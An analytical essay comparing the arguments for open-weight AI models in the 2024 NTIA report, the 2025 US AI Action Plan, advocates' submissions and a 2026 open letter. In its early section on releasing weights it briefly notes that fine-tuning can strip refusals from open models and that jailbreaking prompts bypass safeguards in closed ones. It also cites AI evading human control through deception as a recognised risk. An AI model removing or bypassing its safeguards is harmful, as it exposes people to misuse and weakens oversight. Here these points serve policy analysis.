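# Which arguments for open-weight AI survived the 2025 change of US administration

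## What open weights are and what changed in Washington in 2025

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine its output. Meta, Google, Mistral and others have published the weights of some of their models, though not always their best ones. Other developers keep their weights private and offer access as a service.

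Since 2023 two US administrations have had to decide whether to leave that choice to developers. The Biden administration studied the question and advised against restrictions for the time being. The Trump administration has encouraged open models since July 2025. Both favored openness, but only partly for the same reasons. If the added risk from open weights grows, officials who tolerate them because that risk is small have grounds to reconsider, but officials who want American models to become the world's standard may not.

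### What follows from releasing weights

A language model turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output through a long series of calculations with stored numbers called weights. During training, the developer's software runs the model on many examples and adjusts the weights until the outputs serve a chosen objective. Users of a closed model send inputs and receive outputs through a web page or an API (application programming interface, a way for one program to call another), without having access to the weights.

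*Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) is the Biden administration's main study of what changes when a developer publishes a model's weights. It was written by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department. Its background chapter, *AI Model Weights*, sets out three consequences.

Users can modify an open-weight model by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on new data, such as text in a language the developer neglected. Without any new data, they can also store the weights at lower precision (quantization), delete some of them (pruning) or merge several models. All this takes far less skill, money and computing power than training a model from scratch. People can also modify models for harmful purposes. If a developer has trained a model to refuse requests for help with a cyberattack,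 someone who has the weights can fine-tune the refusals away and share the altered copy. Users can also bypass safeguards in closed models, by "jailbreaking" them with cleverly written prompts or fine-tuning them through an API, but NTIA judged that open-weight models have significantly fewer safeguards overall.

A company that runs a closed model can watch for abuse and cut off a customer, but once it publishes the weights, it can no longer control the model or see how people use it. A hosting site such as Hugging Face may take the files down, but people who already have them can go on sharing them. The French company Mistral AI released its model Mixtral 8x7B over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol designed so that no one party controls it. Since nobody can reliably recall published weights, restrictions work best on models that have not yet been released.

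Users can run an open-weight model on their own machines or on rented computers, so a hospital or bank can use it without sending confidential data to the developer. This also makes misuse harder to monitor. How much harder depends partly on the model's size, because large and heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centers, where legal tools such as takedown requests can be used.

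Most arguments about open weights start from one of these facts, and the facts usually support both sides. For example, the same property that lets a hospital keep patient records in-house also lets a fraudster work unobserved.

### Open-weight, open-source and closed

Open-source AI is a stricter standard than open weights because it also requires the code, information about the training data and a free licence. Officials often treat the two as the same. In the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), reproduced by AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, the White House described "open-source and open-weight" models jointly as models that developers let anyone download and modify. This is usually harmless, but the difference can matter for academic research, which the White House wrote in the same plan often relies on both a model's weights and its training data. A developer who publishes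 only the weights leaves researchers without the training data.

"Open" had no settled meaning when the debate began. NTIA acknowledged this in its request for public comment, published in the Federal Register as *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), and described a gradient from fully closed to fully open. A developer can give the weights only to vetted researchers. It can release a model in stages, so that problems can surface before access widens, or attach a licence that forbids certain uses, although such terms are hard to enforce. It can also publish a base model but keep the consumer product it builds on that model closed.

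The 2024 and 2025 documents differ in scope as well as vocabulary. NTIA limited its 2024 study to "dual-use foundation models", a category from President Biden's executive order on AI. These are models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition's examples are helping non-experts build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. The White House set no such threshold in its 2025 passage on open models. A claim about open models in the 2024 report therefore covers fewer models, and potentially more dangerous ones, than a similar claim in the 2025 plan.

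NTIA's other main tool was marginal risk, meaning the risk that open weights add beyond closed models, other technology and weights already released. If a would-be poisoner could get the same instructions from a search engine, a closed chatbot or a model that has been free to download for a year, one more open model adds no marginal risk of poisoning. NTIA applied the same test to benefits. It also warned that the existence of equally unsafe models does not make it wise to release another. It admitted that, because researchers mostly study models that are already out, the evidence that would justify restricting a model might arrive only after its release.

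### From Biden's order to the orders of 2026

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, on October 30, 2023. In Section 4.6, on open weights, he acknowledged both substantial benefits to innovation and substantial security risks, such as the removal of safeguards, and gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public and report back (Federal Register, 2023). The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked for comments in February 2024, received 332, and published its report in July. It found the evidence insufficient to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be, and its nonbinding advice was that the government monitor the risks and be ready to act. The newsletter Interconnects, in *the white houses plan for open models*, later described the report as positive about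 open models but limited in its power to set an agenda.

Donald Trump revoked Biden's AI order on January 20, 2025, the day he took office. The revocation is one line in Executive Order 14148, which lists 78 actions by the previous administration. Trump confirmed the order's number and date that March in a letter to the Speaker of the House, which appears with the order's text in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). Some accounts instead credit Order 14179, but Trump signed that order on January 23, and its text already refers to Biden's order as revoked. Trump added to the confusion in a December 2025 order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by writing that he had revoked his predecessor's policy "pursuant to" Order 14179.

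Order 14179, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), is better understood as the replacement for Biden's order. It made America's "global AI dominance" the aim of policy. Trump told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with that aim, and to submit an action plan within 180 days. The order does not mention open weights. NTIA's report was produced under Biden's order, so it presumably fell within the review, but it consisted of findings and recommendations, so there was little to rescind and its arguments could still be used.

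The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on July 23, 2025. Trump issued three AI orders the same day, including one on exporting American AI technology, according to the administration's list in *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*. The plan's passage headed "Encourage Open-Source and Open-Weight AI" leaves the choice between open and closed release to the developer and asks the federal government to create "a supportive environment for open models". Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) called this support unexpected, because some members of the administration worried that China was benefiting from knowledge the United States shared.

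On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which concerns models with advanced cyber capabilities. It directed officials to develop a classified benchmarking process, which the director of the National Security Agency would use to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that these provisions do not authorize mandatory licensing of new models. This order, too, does not mention open weights.

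Open-weight models came up when officials worked out the details of the White House's AI vetting plan. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported in August that the unpublished framework would not apply to open-weight models, citing three people familiar with it. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, described a narrower exemption in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) ("White House AI review excludes US open-weight models"). In its account, the exemption covers American open-weight models, and open-weight models that escape review at first may face it later if their capabilities jump. A blanket exemption would be based on openness itself, whereas one that ends when capabilities jump would be based on open models being less capable for now.

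After the June order, the White House unveiled another executive order, on "super intelligence", together with an industry accord on September 29, 2026. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies rather than regulating them.

### How to tell whether an argument survived

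An argument's premises or conclusion can change while its wording stays much the same. The broad conclusion here is that the US government should leave developers free to release weights, and perhaps help them do it. An argument counts as kept if the later text has the same premises and conclusion, as recast if the later text has the same conclusion but new premises, and as dropped if the later text does not contain it.

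These labels are useful only if the conclusion is broad. NTIA supported release "at this time" and paired its support with monitoring, while the White House attached no such condition to its 2025 passage on open models. If the conclusion included that condition, hardly any argument could count as kept. It makes more sense to treat "open for as long as the risks stay low" as a separate argument.

An argument can persist in government texts, among advocates, or in both. Officials may drop an argument that companies still make, or adopt one that its first advocates have abandoned, so it is necessary to say where an argument was dropped. An argument's absence from a text is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a short text will omit points its writers accept. NTIA had nearly fifty pages to weigh benefits against risks, while the White House gave open models one short passage in a plan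 that also covers factories, job training and government procurement. Survival does not show that an argument is sound, since a false premise can pass from one administration to the next.

Both administrations presented open weights as good for smaller firms, but their arguments about competition had different premises. In 2024 NTIA wrote that open models "decentralize AI market control from a few large AI developers". Its premise was that a few companies hold too much of the market and that open weights spread control more widely. This fitted the rest of Biden's policy, as he had told agencies in Order 14110 to address "concentrated control of key inputs" and to stop dominant firms from disadvantaging competitors. In 2025 the White House wrote that startups can use open models "without being dependent on a closed model provider". Its premise concerned a single customer's dependence on its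 supplier, which a startup avoids by having the model's weights.

These premises are different because a market can have one problem without the other. If a market has twenty closed providers of similar size, no small group controls it, so NTIA's argument barely applies, yet a startup that has built its product around one provider still depends on that provider. If a market has three dominant companies that publish all their weights, the startup is free of its supplier in the sense the White House had in mind, but those companies still decide which models exist. The argument therefore counts as recast.

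The White House did not state the old premise about concentration, so officials are not committed to it. Someone who wanted action against dominant AI companies could cite NTIA's sentence in support but would get little help from the White House's. Someone could argue, with some justification, that the premise is still implied, because dependence on a provider matters only when providers are few. NTIA itself had written in its request for comment that smaller players could add value by adjusting large developers' models, which is close to the 2025 point.

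In the same week of January 2025 in which Trump took office, the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of R1, a model that rivaled leading American ones. Any difference between the texts of July 2024 and July 2025 could come from the new president, from DeepSeek, or from another year of progress in AI, and the order of events does not show which. But DeepSeek cannot be the origin of the geopolitical case for open weights, because NTIA was already writing in February 2024, almost eleven months before R1, that open models could help people resist authoritarian regimes and advance American foreign policy goals. R1 may well have led officials to rely on that case more heavily.

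## What the 2024 and 2025 government documents say for open models

The White House's 2025 case for open models is eight sentences long and repeats most of the arguments NTIA made in 2024. It omits NTIA's arguments that open weights let outsiders check what developers have built and that they help keep the public safe. How much these omissions mean depends on each document's purpose.

### How NTIA arranged its case

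NTIA drew its findings largely from public comments, along with two public events and other outreach to policy and technology experts. It sorted the material under five headings: public safety, geopolitics, society, competition (with innovation and research), and uncertainty about the future. Under each of the first four, it listed the risks of openness and then the benefits.

Under public safety, NTIA listed benefits for defense and oversight. Security teams can adapt an open model to detect cyberattacks without sending sensitive data to an outside company. Academics and nonprofits that have no models of their own can study how models fail, and independent auditors can check a developer's claims about safety. NTIA weighed these benefits against the risk that open models will help non-experts make weapons, or help attackers find and exploit software flaws.

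In the geopolitics chapter, NTIA expected foreign governments and companies with access to free American models to have less reason to build their own or use a rival's. It also hoped for closer ties with partners that support open models, including South Korea, Taiwan and France, and for AI built on democratic values. But the same models could strengthen the armed forces of "countries of concern" and undercut American controls on exports of advanced chips.

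In the chapter on society, NTIA credited open models with aiding medical and environmental research, giving artists and small businesses cheap tools, and letting more people test models for discrimination. The chapter also contained its strongest evidence of harm. NTIA judged that open models had already increased the risk from AI-generated child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images beyond that posed by closed models and older technology. Most of the models involved were too small to meet the study's definition of a dual-use foundation model.

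On competition, NTIA argued that open weights make it cheaper for small firms to enter the market for AI products and bring more people into research. They also add variety, which matters because a flaw in one dominant model would spread to every product built on it. NTIA doubted that open weights would change competition much among developers of the most advanced models, who need enormous computing power. It also warned that open weights could make the market look competitive while a few companies still controlled the computers and the skilled staff.

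NTIA argued that openness lets more people find uses for a technology, including uses its makers did not foresee, so open models will probably increase both benefits and risks. It wrote that models were changing too fast to say whether the risks of open weights outweighed the benefits, either overall or within a single chapter.

NTIA then considered three policies. The government could restrict the release of weights, monitor the risks and build its ability to respond, or accept and perhaps promote openness. NTIA chose the second. It argued that restrictions would slow safety research, push investment and talent abroad, cut off the evidence needed to judge the risks, and achieve little if other countries kept releasing models. Some commenters added that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights. NTIA objected that the third policy would make new risks harder for the government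 to understand, and that incentives for openness could make many of them worse.

NTIA found that the evidence could show neither that restrictions were warranted nor that they never would be. This finding was not quite neutral, because the second claim is much harder to establish. It requires ruling out danger from every future model, which nobody could have done in 2024, while the first requires only evidence about current models. In practice, NTIA put the burden on those who wanted restrictions, writing that limits on access "should require significant evidence of risk".

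### The eight sentences of 2025

The open-model passage in the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) is about 165 words long and is followed by five recommended actions. Its first sentence defines open models as ones that "anyone in the world" may download. NTIA based its worries about foreign armed forces on the same fact, but the White House moved directly to the benefits.

The second sentence is about startups' dependence on closed providers. The White House counted freedom from that dependence as a benefit for innovation, whereas NTIA had mostly discussed it under competition.

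In the third sentence, the White House argued that open models help businesses and governments adopt AI, because many of them hold sensitive data they cannot send to the vendor of a closed model. NTIA had treated confidentiality as a benefit in itself, while the White House treated the need for it as an obstacle to adoption that open models remove. This fits the next part of the plan, where the White House blamed slow adoption, particularly in large organizations, for holding back AI's potential.

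The White House called open models "essential for academic research". NTIA had been more cautious, and thought the net benefit to research and development might be limited because researchers also need computing power and training data. NTIA had also named subjects that researchers could study with open weights, including safety, bias and efficiency, while the White House mentioned only "scientifically rigorous experiments".

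The White House then argues that America needs "leading open models founded on American values" because open models "could become global standards" in academic research and some areas of business, which gives them "geostrategic value". It does not explain here why a country should want its models to become standards, but it had written in the plan's introduction that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem "will set global AI standards and reap broad ...".

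With that premise, the argument is that people around the world will build on the best open models available and the country supplying them will gain wealth and influence, so that country should be the United States. The premises don't favor America in particular, since an excellent Chinese model could also become a standard. This is presumably why the White House wrote of a need for American ones. NTIA had similarly argued that wide use of American open models would help the United States set global norms for AI. But it hoped the norms would favor AI tools that "promote the enjoyment of human rights", and it did not mention military benefits in that passage.

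According to the eighth sentence, whether to release a model is "fundamentally up to the developer", and the government should support open models. It omits NTIA's proviso "at this time". Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, took the sentence to mean the government can do little about the leading laboratories except avoid interfering with them. He concluded that someone would have to fund other organizations to build strong open models.

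The recommended actions do not go that far, and only the last of the five mentions open models at all:

- The government should help startups and academics get large amounts of computing power without long contracts, by encouraging a financial market for it like those for commodities.
- It should work with technology companies to give researchers more computing power, models, data and software through the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a pilot program of the National Science Foundation.
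- It should put NAIRR on a lasting footing.
- It should publish a new national plan for AI research and development.
- NTIA should bring interested parties together to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models.

The first four would help people who train or study models whether or not they publish weights, and none of the five pays a developer to release a model. Lambert, who had co-written a public comment on the plan, welcomed the plan but saw this gap. NAIRR gives small amounts of computing power to many groups, which does not help anyone build a large open model. American companies also had little commercial reason to release one.

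Support for NAIRR also continued from 2024 to 2025. NTIA recommended monitoring open models and giving them some support, though it decided against promoting openness as an overall policy. It suggested subsidies and named NAIRR as a promising example.

### Where China and safety appear in the plan

The 2025 passage contains no mention of China, and none of safety, security or risk. All of these come up elsewhere in the plan.

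In the full text on AGORA, immediately before the passage, the White House asked the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, to examine Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. Much later it promised to counter Chinese influence in international organizations. Interconnects listed these as the plan's only mentions of China, but the White House also contrasted America's stagnant energy capacity with China's growing grid in the part on infrastructure. It did not discuss Chinese open models as competitors to American ones in any of these places. Lambert thought it was hard to admit in a document of this kind that Chinese models were outcompeting American research. In its geopolitics chapter, NTIA referred to "countries of concern" and "foreign adversaries" without naming China.

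The White House opened the plan's international section by saying it wanted to prevent adversaries "from free-riding on our innovation and investment". It is hard to see how it could do that with a model that anyone can download, and the plan doesn't address the conflict. The controls it recommended mostly concern chips and chipmaking equipment, so the White House may not have had model weights in mind. NTIA had discussed this conflict, and worried that open weights would let rivals avoid some of the hardware spending that export controls are meant to make difficult.

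The White House discussed safety mainly in a section on national security risks from the most powerful models, which named cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. It wanted CAISI to test for these risks with the developers, and did not distinguish open models from closed ones. Its reasoning still resembles NTIA's. The White House expected the risks in leading American models to be "a preview" of what foreign adversaries would soon possess, while NTIA had expected the abilities of leading closed models to appear in open ones within months or years. In both cases, testing the leading models gives warning of what adversaries or open models will later be able to do.

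The White House also called for research into how AI systems work and how to control them, and proposed an event where American academics would test systems for weaknesses. NTIA had argued that open weights make such research possible outside the large companies. The White House supported both the research and open models, but did not present either as a reason for the other.

### The arguments side by side

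The two bodies made the eight arguments below, given in their own words. "Absent" means that an argument is not in the plan's open-model passage, though it may appear elsewhere in the plan.

| Argument | NTIA, July 2024 | White House, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation | "can catalyze creativity and innovation" | "unique value for innovation" |
| Data control | "without sharing data with third parties" | "sensitive data that they cannot send to closed model vendors" |
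| Competition | "decentralize AI market control" | "without being dependent on a closed model provider" |
| Research | "contribute more effectively to AI research and development" | "essential for academic research" |
| Transparency | "facilitate transparency and accountability" | absent |
| Public safety | "propel AI safety research" | absent |
| Geopolitics | "increase global adoption of U.S. origin models" | "geostrategic value" |
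| Values | "AI that aligns with democratic values" | "founded on American values" |

Quotations this short make the texts look more alike than they are. NTIA qualified many of its claims, noting, for example, that applications built on open weights would not necessarily preserve democratic values. The White House made fewer claims and stated them more confidently, hedging only the one about global standards, with "could" and "some areas".

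### A study and a plan

Biden's order, as NTIA quoted it in its request for comment, covered risks as well as benefits, so officials had to discuss the reasons against openness. Trump's order, in the Federal Register, called for "an action plan to achieve the policy" of American dominance, so officials needed only to explain how open models would serve that goal.

Restriction was one of the three options NTIA considered, so NTIA warned that it would drive talent abroad. The White House did not present restriction as an option and had no need to argue against it, which accounts for some of the missing arguments.

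The 2024 and 2025 documents also differ in their use of evidence. Crouse (2025), in *White House Rescinds Biden AI Plan, Unveils Trump's AI Action Initiatives*, reported that the White House drew on more than 10,000 public comments, about thirty times NTIA's 332. But those comments informed a plan for AI policy as a whole, whereas NTIA asked specifically about open weights. NTIA also cited individual commenters in its notes, so readers can trace many of its claims, while the 2025 passage on open models has no notes.

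Of the three policies NTIA considered, the 2025 White House position is closest to promoting openness, which NTIA had turned down. An analyst at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, called the embrace of open models as "a strategic imperative" one of the most striking departures from the Biden administration. The analyst is right about the strategic emphasis, but the comment could mislead readers into thinking that support for open models was new. In July 2024, Fortune (2024) reported that the Biden White House was "coming out in favor of" open-source AI. The NTIA (2024) press release, *NTIA Supports Open Models to Promote AI Innovation*, described the agency's recommendations as "embracing openness" and included a statement by the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, connecting openness with American leadership. The 2025 passage differs mainly in basing more of its case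 on strategy and in leaving out the monitoring that NTIA had paired with its support.

### How much the omissions prove

The two "absent" entries might only reflect the difference in length. One can check this against the fact sheet that NTIA (2024) issued on the day it published the report, which is about as long as the 2025 passage and its recommended actions combined. Only one sentence in the fact sheet explains the benefits of open models, namely that developers can build on earlier work, which brings AI tools within reach of small companies, researchers, nonprofits and individuals. Most of the rest describes how the government should watch for risks and respond to them.

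NTIA left confidentiality, market concentration and the geopolitical benefits out of that fact sheet, but it had not rejected them, since it included all three in the full report published the same day. The White House's silence about audits and safety research is likewise weak evidence that it rejected those arguments. NTIA had not put audits and safety research first either. Its executive summary opened with the benefits of wider participation in research and development, a less concentrated market and control over data.

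The documents differ in priorities as well as length. In about a page of text, NTIA wrote mostly about risk, while the White House did not discuss it.

An omission is also stronger evidence that the White House rejected an argument when other parts of the plan support that reading. NTIA had argued that open weights let more people test models for discrimination, for instance in lending, housing and health care. The White House left this out of its open-model passage, and in the preceding section it told officials to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from the government's guidelines on AI risk. Although it wanted models free from "top-down ideological bias", which is a different complaint, it did not suggest using open weights to look for such bias. The omission of NTIA's argument therefore looks deliberate. The White House gave no similar instruction against audits or safety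 research, and in several places it asked for more testing of AI systems. It seems to have left out the safety arguments for open weights without rejecting them.

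## What the same advocates told each administration

Several organizations that submitted comments on open models to NTIA in 2024 also wrote to the Trump administration in 2025 while it was preparing its AI plan, so their arguments to the two administrations can be compared. Meta, OpenAI, Hugging Face and Mozilla all kept their general position. Meta and OpenAI largely changed their reasons, Hugging Face changed some of its reasons, and Mozilla changed very little.

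NTIA was preparing a study and the White House was preparing a plan, which affected the replies as well as the final documents. The White House announcement, quoted in Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*, asked for policies that would "enhance America's position as an AI powerhouse" and spare companies burdensome rules. Even a company whose opinions hadn't changed would have written more about risk to NTIA and more about foreign competitors to the White House.

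### Meta

Meta was already using American leadership as an argument for open models during the Biden administration. Meta (2024) opened its comment to NTIA by calling open source the foundation of American innovation and technological leadership. It warned that if the United States restricted open models, models from other countries would take their place and might not reflect American values.

Meta also wrote at length about releasing models responsibly. It acknowledged a tradeoff between risk and reward, and wrote that not every model should be open. It named models it had held back, including Audiobox, an audio generator that people could use to impersonate someone's voice. It supported the AI Safety Institute's work on testing. It also argued that closed models give an "illusion of security" because they can leak, while outside scrutiny finds flaws in open ones. Meta had reason to reassure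 officials at the time. Semafor reported that Meta and other companies ran publicity campaigns because they saw the Biden administration as less friendly to open models.

In November 2024, while Biden was still in office, Meta was promoting the use of its Llama models by national security agencies. Meta wrote in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (2024) that such uses would help establish American open-source standards in a "global race for AI leadership".

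By March 2025, Meta was putting the race with China first. It told the White House that open models were essential "to win the AI race against China and ensure American AI dominance", in a passage Platformer quoted. Trump had used the word "dominance" in Order 14179. Meta added that export controls on open models would let companies like DeepSeek set the world's standard and spread authoritarian values. In 2024 it had made the same argument about unnamed "other countries".

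Platformer also reported that the word "safety" did not occur in Meta's submission. Its counts may be unreliable, because it found the word only once in OpenAI's submission, where it occurs at least three times. PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want* reports that Meta still offered greater security as one reason for federal agencies to use open models. So leadership became the main argument, security became less prominent, and the account of risks and models held back seems to have disappeared.

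### OpenAI

OpenAI, which mostly sells access to closed models, gave NTIA the most cautious account of the four. OpenAI (2024) said it had released GPT-2 in stages in 2019 to see whether people misused it, and had offered GPT-3 only through an API so that it could respond to misuse. It had recently worked with Microsoft to disrupt state-backed hackers who were using its models, which it could not have done if the hackers had been running the models on their own hardware.

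OpenAI proposed that developers of very expensive models assess them for catastrophic risks before release, whether or not they planned to publish the weights. For open weights, it said the tests should include what a malicious user could achieve by fine-tuning. It also said open weights had benefits, such as enabling academic research on how models work, and concluded that the best American AI ecosystem would include both open and closed releases.

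A year later the conclusion was almost the same. Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, told the White House that open versus closed was a false choice and that "we need both", but now because the two together would encourage other countries to build "on American rails". Lehane began the submission by quoting Trump's order, then described a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". The submission still mentioned cyberattacks and weapons, as national security risks that the government should help companies manage. It left out the earlier point that a developer can cut off hackers only if it keeps the weights. By the definitions used here, OpenAI had recast its argument.

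OpenAI went further in August 2025, when it released its most capable open-weight models up to then. In *Open weights and AI for all* (2025), it began with access, writing that the next frontier was partly about "who gets to use it". It then described AI models as a form of soft power and hoped that "swing states" would build on democratic rather than autocratic AI. It also said it had designed the models to align with US policy priorities, and praised the Action Plan.

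In its August post, OpenAI called this a consistent theme in its work and quoted its March 2025 submission as evidence. It could also have cited its 2024 comment to NTIA, in which it said both kinds of release were valuable. But in that comment it also discussed the difficulty of stopping misuse once weights are public, which it left out of the post. The post came from OpenAI's global affairs team, so the omission does not show that the company had stopped testing its models for misuse.

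### Hugging Face and Mozilla

Hugging Face, which runs the most widely used site for sharing models, answered NTIA's questions one by one in 2024, so the order of its arguments means little. Hugging Face (2024) mostly discussed who should be able to examine a model. It wanted access for organizations with no ties to the developer, and thought this could work without full release if an independent body approved each research project. It argued that openness about data and weights helps people find biases. It considered open weights riskier than an API when, among other conditions, an attacker needs to fine-tune the model in ways the API does not allow and the API's safeguards can withstand simple tricks.

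In its March 2025 submission, Hugging Face (2025) put American leadership and economic value first, cheap and efficient models second, and security third. It still wanted outsiders to evaluate models, but moved this down into the detailed recommendations. It dropped the discussion of bias, as the White House did in its case for open models that July. Hugging Face mentioned "American values" once and did not name China.

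Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, did bring up China soon after the plan came out, opening a VentureBeat article with the race against China and with DeepSeek's R1, whose success meant that "American AI was being built on Chinese foundations" for the first time. Later in the article, Delangue called open models transparent and auditable, and urged the American AI community to drop the "open is not safe" narrative. Hugging Face thus made its strongest appeal to rivalry with China in the technology press, after the administration had already endorsed open models.

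Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, first argued for openness on safety grounds. Its *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, published in October 2023, ends by calling openness "an antidote, not a poison" for AI safety. More than 1,800 people signed it, including researchers at Meta and Hugging Face. The signatories admitted that people can abuse open models, but argued that the same is true of closed ones and that public scrutiny makes technology safer. The last aim they listed was to lower barriers for new companies. Ministers from France and Taiwan also signed, so the statement was not aimed only at Washington.

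Mozilla was already listing innovation and competition before safety while Biden was president. In a March 2024 post about its response to NTIA, Mozilla (2024) described openness as vital to "innovation, competition, and accountability", and listed safety and security under accountability. A year later, Mozilla (2025) asked the Trump administration to prioritize "openness, competition, and accountability". It opposed export controls on open models and said that promoting these models would lead to more of the world's products being built on American AI, but it did not name China.

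Mozilla also told the new administration, which wanted fewer rules, that "well-designed regulation is needed" to reduce AI's risks, as MLex reported in *Mozilla calls for strong federal AI rules, open-source investment* (2025). Of the four advocates, Mozilla changed its message the least for the new administration.

### The letter of July 2026

On July 24, 2026, Microsoft published an open letter titled *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It had 25 signatories at first, including Nvidia and Meta. Constantin (2026) reported in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not signed. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), dated the same day, listed 32 signatories, by then including OpenAI. The list later grew to about 270 names, including Google, Amazon, Hugging Face and Mozilla,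 but not Anthropic.

The letter came out while officials were considering whether to bar American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Three days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had accused Chinese developers of stealing from American closed models and threatened sanctions, according to Wang Zhiyuan's 2026 essay on the Chinese site Huxiu, *通篇不提中国AI的公开信* ("An open letter that never mentions Chinese AI").

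The signatories began with open-source software, which now supports most of the internet and many military and scientific systems. They argued that the United States faces a similar choice with AI, and that its leadership will depend on how widely AI spreads through the economy rather than on any single frontier model. Then they made three economic arguments:

- **Access:** startups, universities and public institutions can build on advanced models without training their own, and can save the most expensive models for the hardest problems.
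- **Competition:** open weights create rivalry among model developers and also in chips, cloud computing and applications, which lowers prices and keeps the gains from AI out of "a few hands".
- **Customer control:** organizations can keep their own data, avoid dependence on one provider and own the improvements they make.

They turned to the dangers only after this. They conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of the weights they release, and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They thought prohibition was the wrong response, since defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. They also argued that openness "may be one of the most important paths to AI safety and security", because outsiders can test open models, while relying on a few closed ones creates single points of failure.

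The signatories asked policymakers to give startups and researchers more access to computing power, to invest in shared datasets, tools and evaluation frameworks, and to avoid "premature restrictions". They also asked for narrow remedies against unlawful copying of closed models, rather than broad limits on distillation (training one model on another's outputs). The word "premature" allows for later restrictions, much as NTIA's "at this time" did. But the signatories wanted protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms" and did not ask for NTIA's monitoring.

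The letter does not mention China or American values. Its nearest thing to an argument from rivalry is a warning that restrictions could "drive innovation overseas". The South China Morning Post nevertheless introduced Chow's *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models* (2026) by describing the letter as a plea not to drive users to Chinese AI systems. The signatories did use two of NTIA's arguments that the White House had left out of its 2025 passage on open models: that a few companies might control too much of AI, and that open weights help make AI safe.

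By July 27 Anthropic was the only major AI lab that had not signed, as Constantin (2026) noted in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*. That day its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Our position on open-weights models* (2026) that Anthropic had never advocated a ban. He called open-weight models a public good only if they lacked dangerous capabilities, a condition the signatories had not set.

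### Changed beliefs or chosen reasons

The advocates may have made all these shifts because they changed their minds, perhaps because DeepSeek had shown them how good Chinese open models were. Or they may have chosen whichever of their reasons the reader was most likely to accept. If they changed their minds, they should give the new reasons to every reader from then on, whereas advocates who suit their reasons to the reader should return to old ones when those become useful again.

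Meta fits the second explanation better. It had already warned about rival countries in 2024, so warning about China in 2025 did not require a change of belief. Meta also still worried about risk. Its March 2025 submission reportedly never used the word "safety", but four months later its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the dangers of advanced AI might require Meta to be selective about which models it opened. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*, saw this as a sign that Meta might be preparing to release less. But Zuckerberg's statement is close to what Meta had told NTIA, so the March 2025 submission looks like the exception. Zuckerberg may also have had business reasons, since Meta had told NTIA that giving away a costly model might not make business sense.

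A change of audience probably doesn't fully explain OpenAI's shift. After DeepSeek's success in January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" on openness, Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI released open weights that August. Publishing a model is a much bigger commitment than rewording a submission, so OpenAI had probably either changed its view of openness or come to fear losing developers to free Chinese models. Neither explains why it presented the release as support for the administration's plan. OpenAI may have changed its mind about releasing weights and still chosen its stated reasons to suit the administration.

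The 2026 letter is a better test, because Trump was president in both 2025 and 2026. If the advocates had concluded in 2025 that rivalry with China was the best reason for open weights, the letter would probably make that argument. Delangue had also stopped leading with China. In an interview just before the letter came out, published as *Hugging Face's CEO on Open Source AI, Model Routing* (2026), he argued that the industry's future depends on competition rather than consolidation.

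In March 2025 Meta was worried about export controls on American open models, and China was a good argument against them. In July 2026 officials were instead considering restrictions on Chinese models, and any mention of China would have helped the case for them. This suggests that advocates choose their reasons to fit the policy they fear, as well as the president they are addressing. That isn't dishonest if they believe all the reasons.

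The need for broad agreement may also explain part of the omission, since a text that 270 organizations can sign has to leave out whatever some of them dislike. The signatories include Mistral from France, Siemens from Germany and Lenovo from China. These companies had little reason to endorse American values, although they did sign a letter with "American AI Leadership" in its title.

Most of the signatories also stood to gain from what they asked for. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, Microsoft and Amazon host open models for paying customers, and companies that buy AI benefit when it gets cheaper. Wang argued that cutting off cheap Chinese models would push many American startups toward closed suppliers they could not afford. The signatures are also not all independent. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, two investors in startups, each signed, and so did the American Innovators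 Network, a lobbying group whose founding they had led. Interconnects, the newsletter cited earlier for its views on the Action Plan, signed as well.

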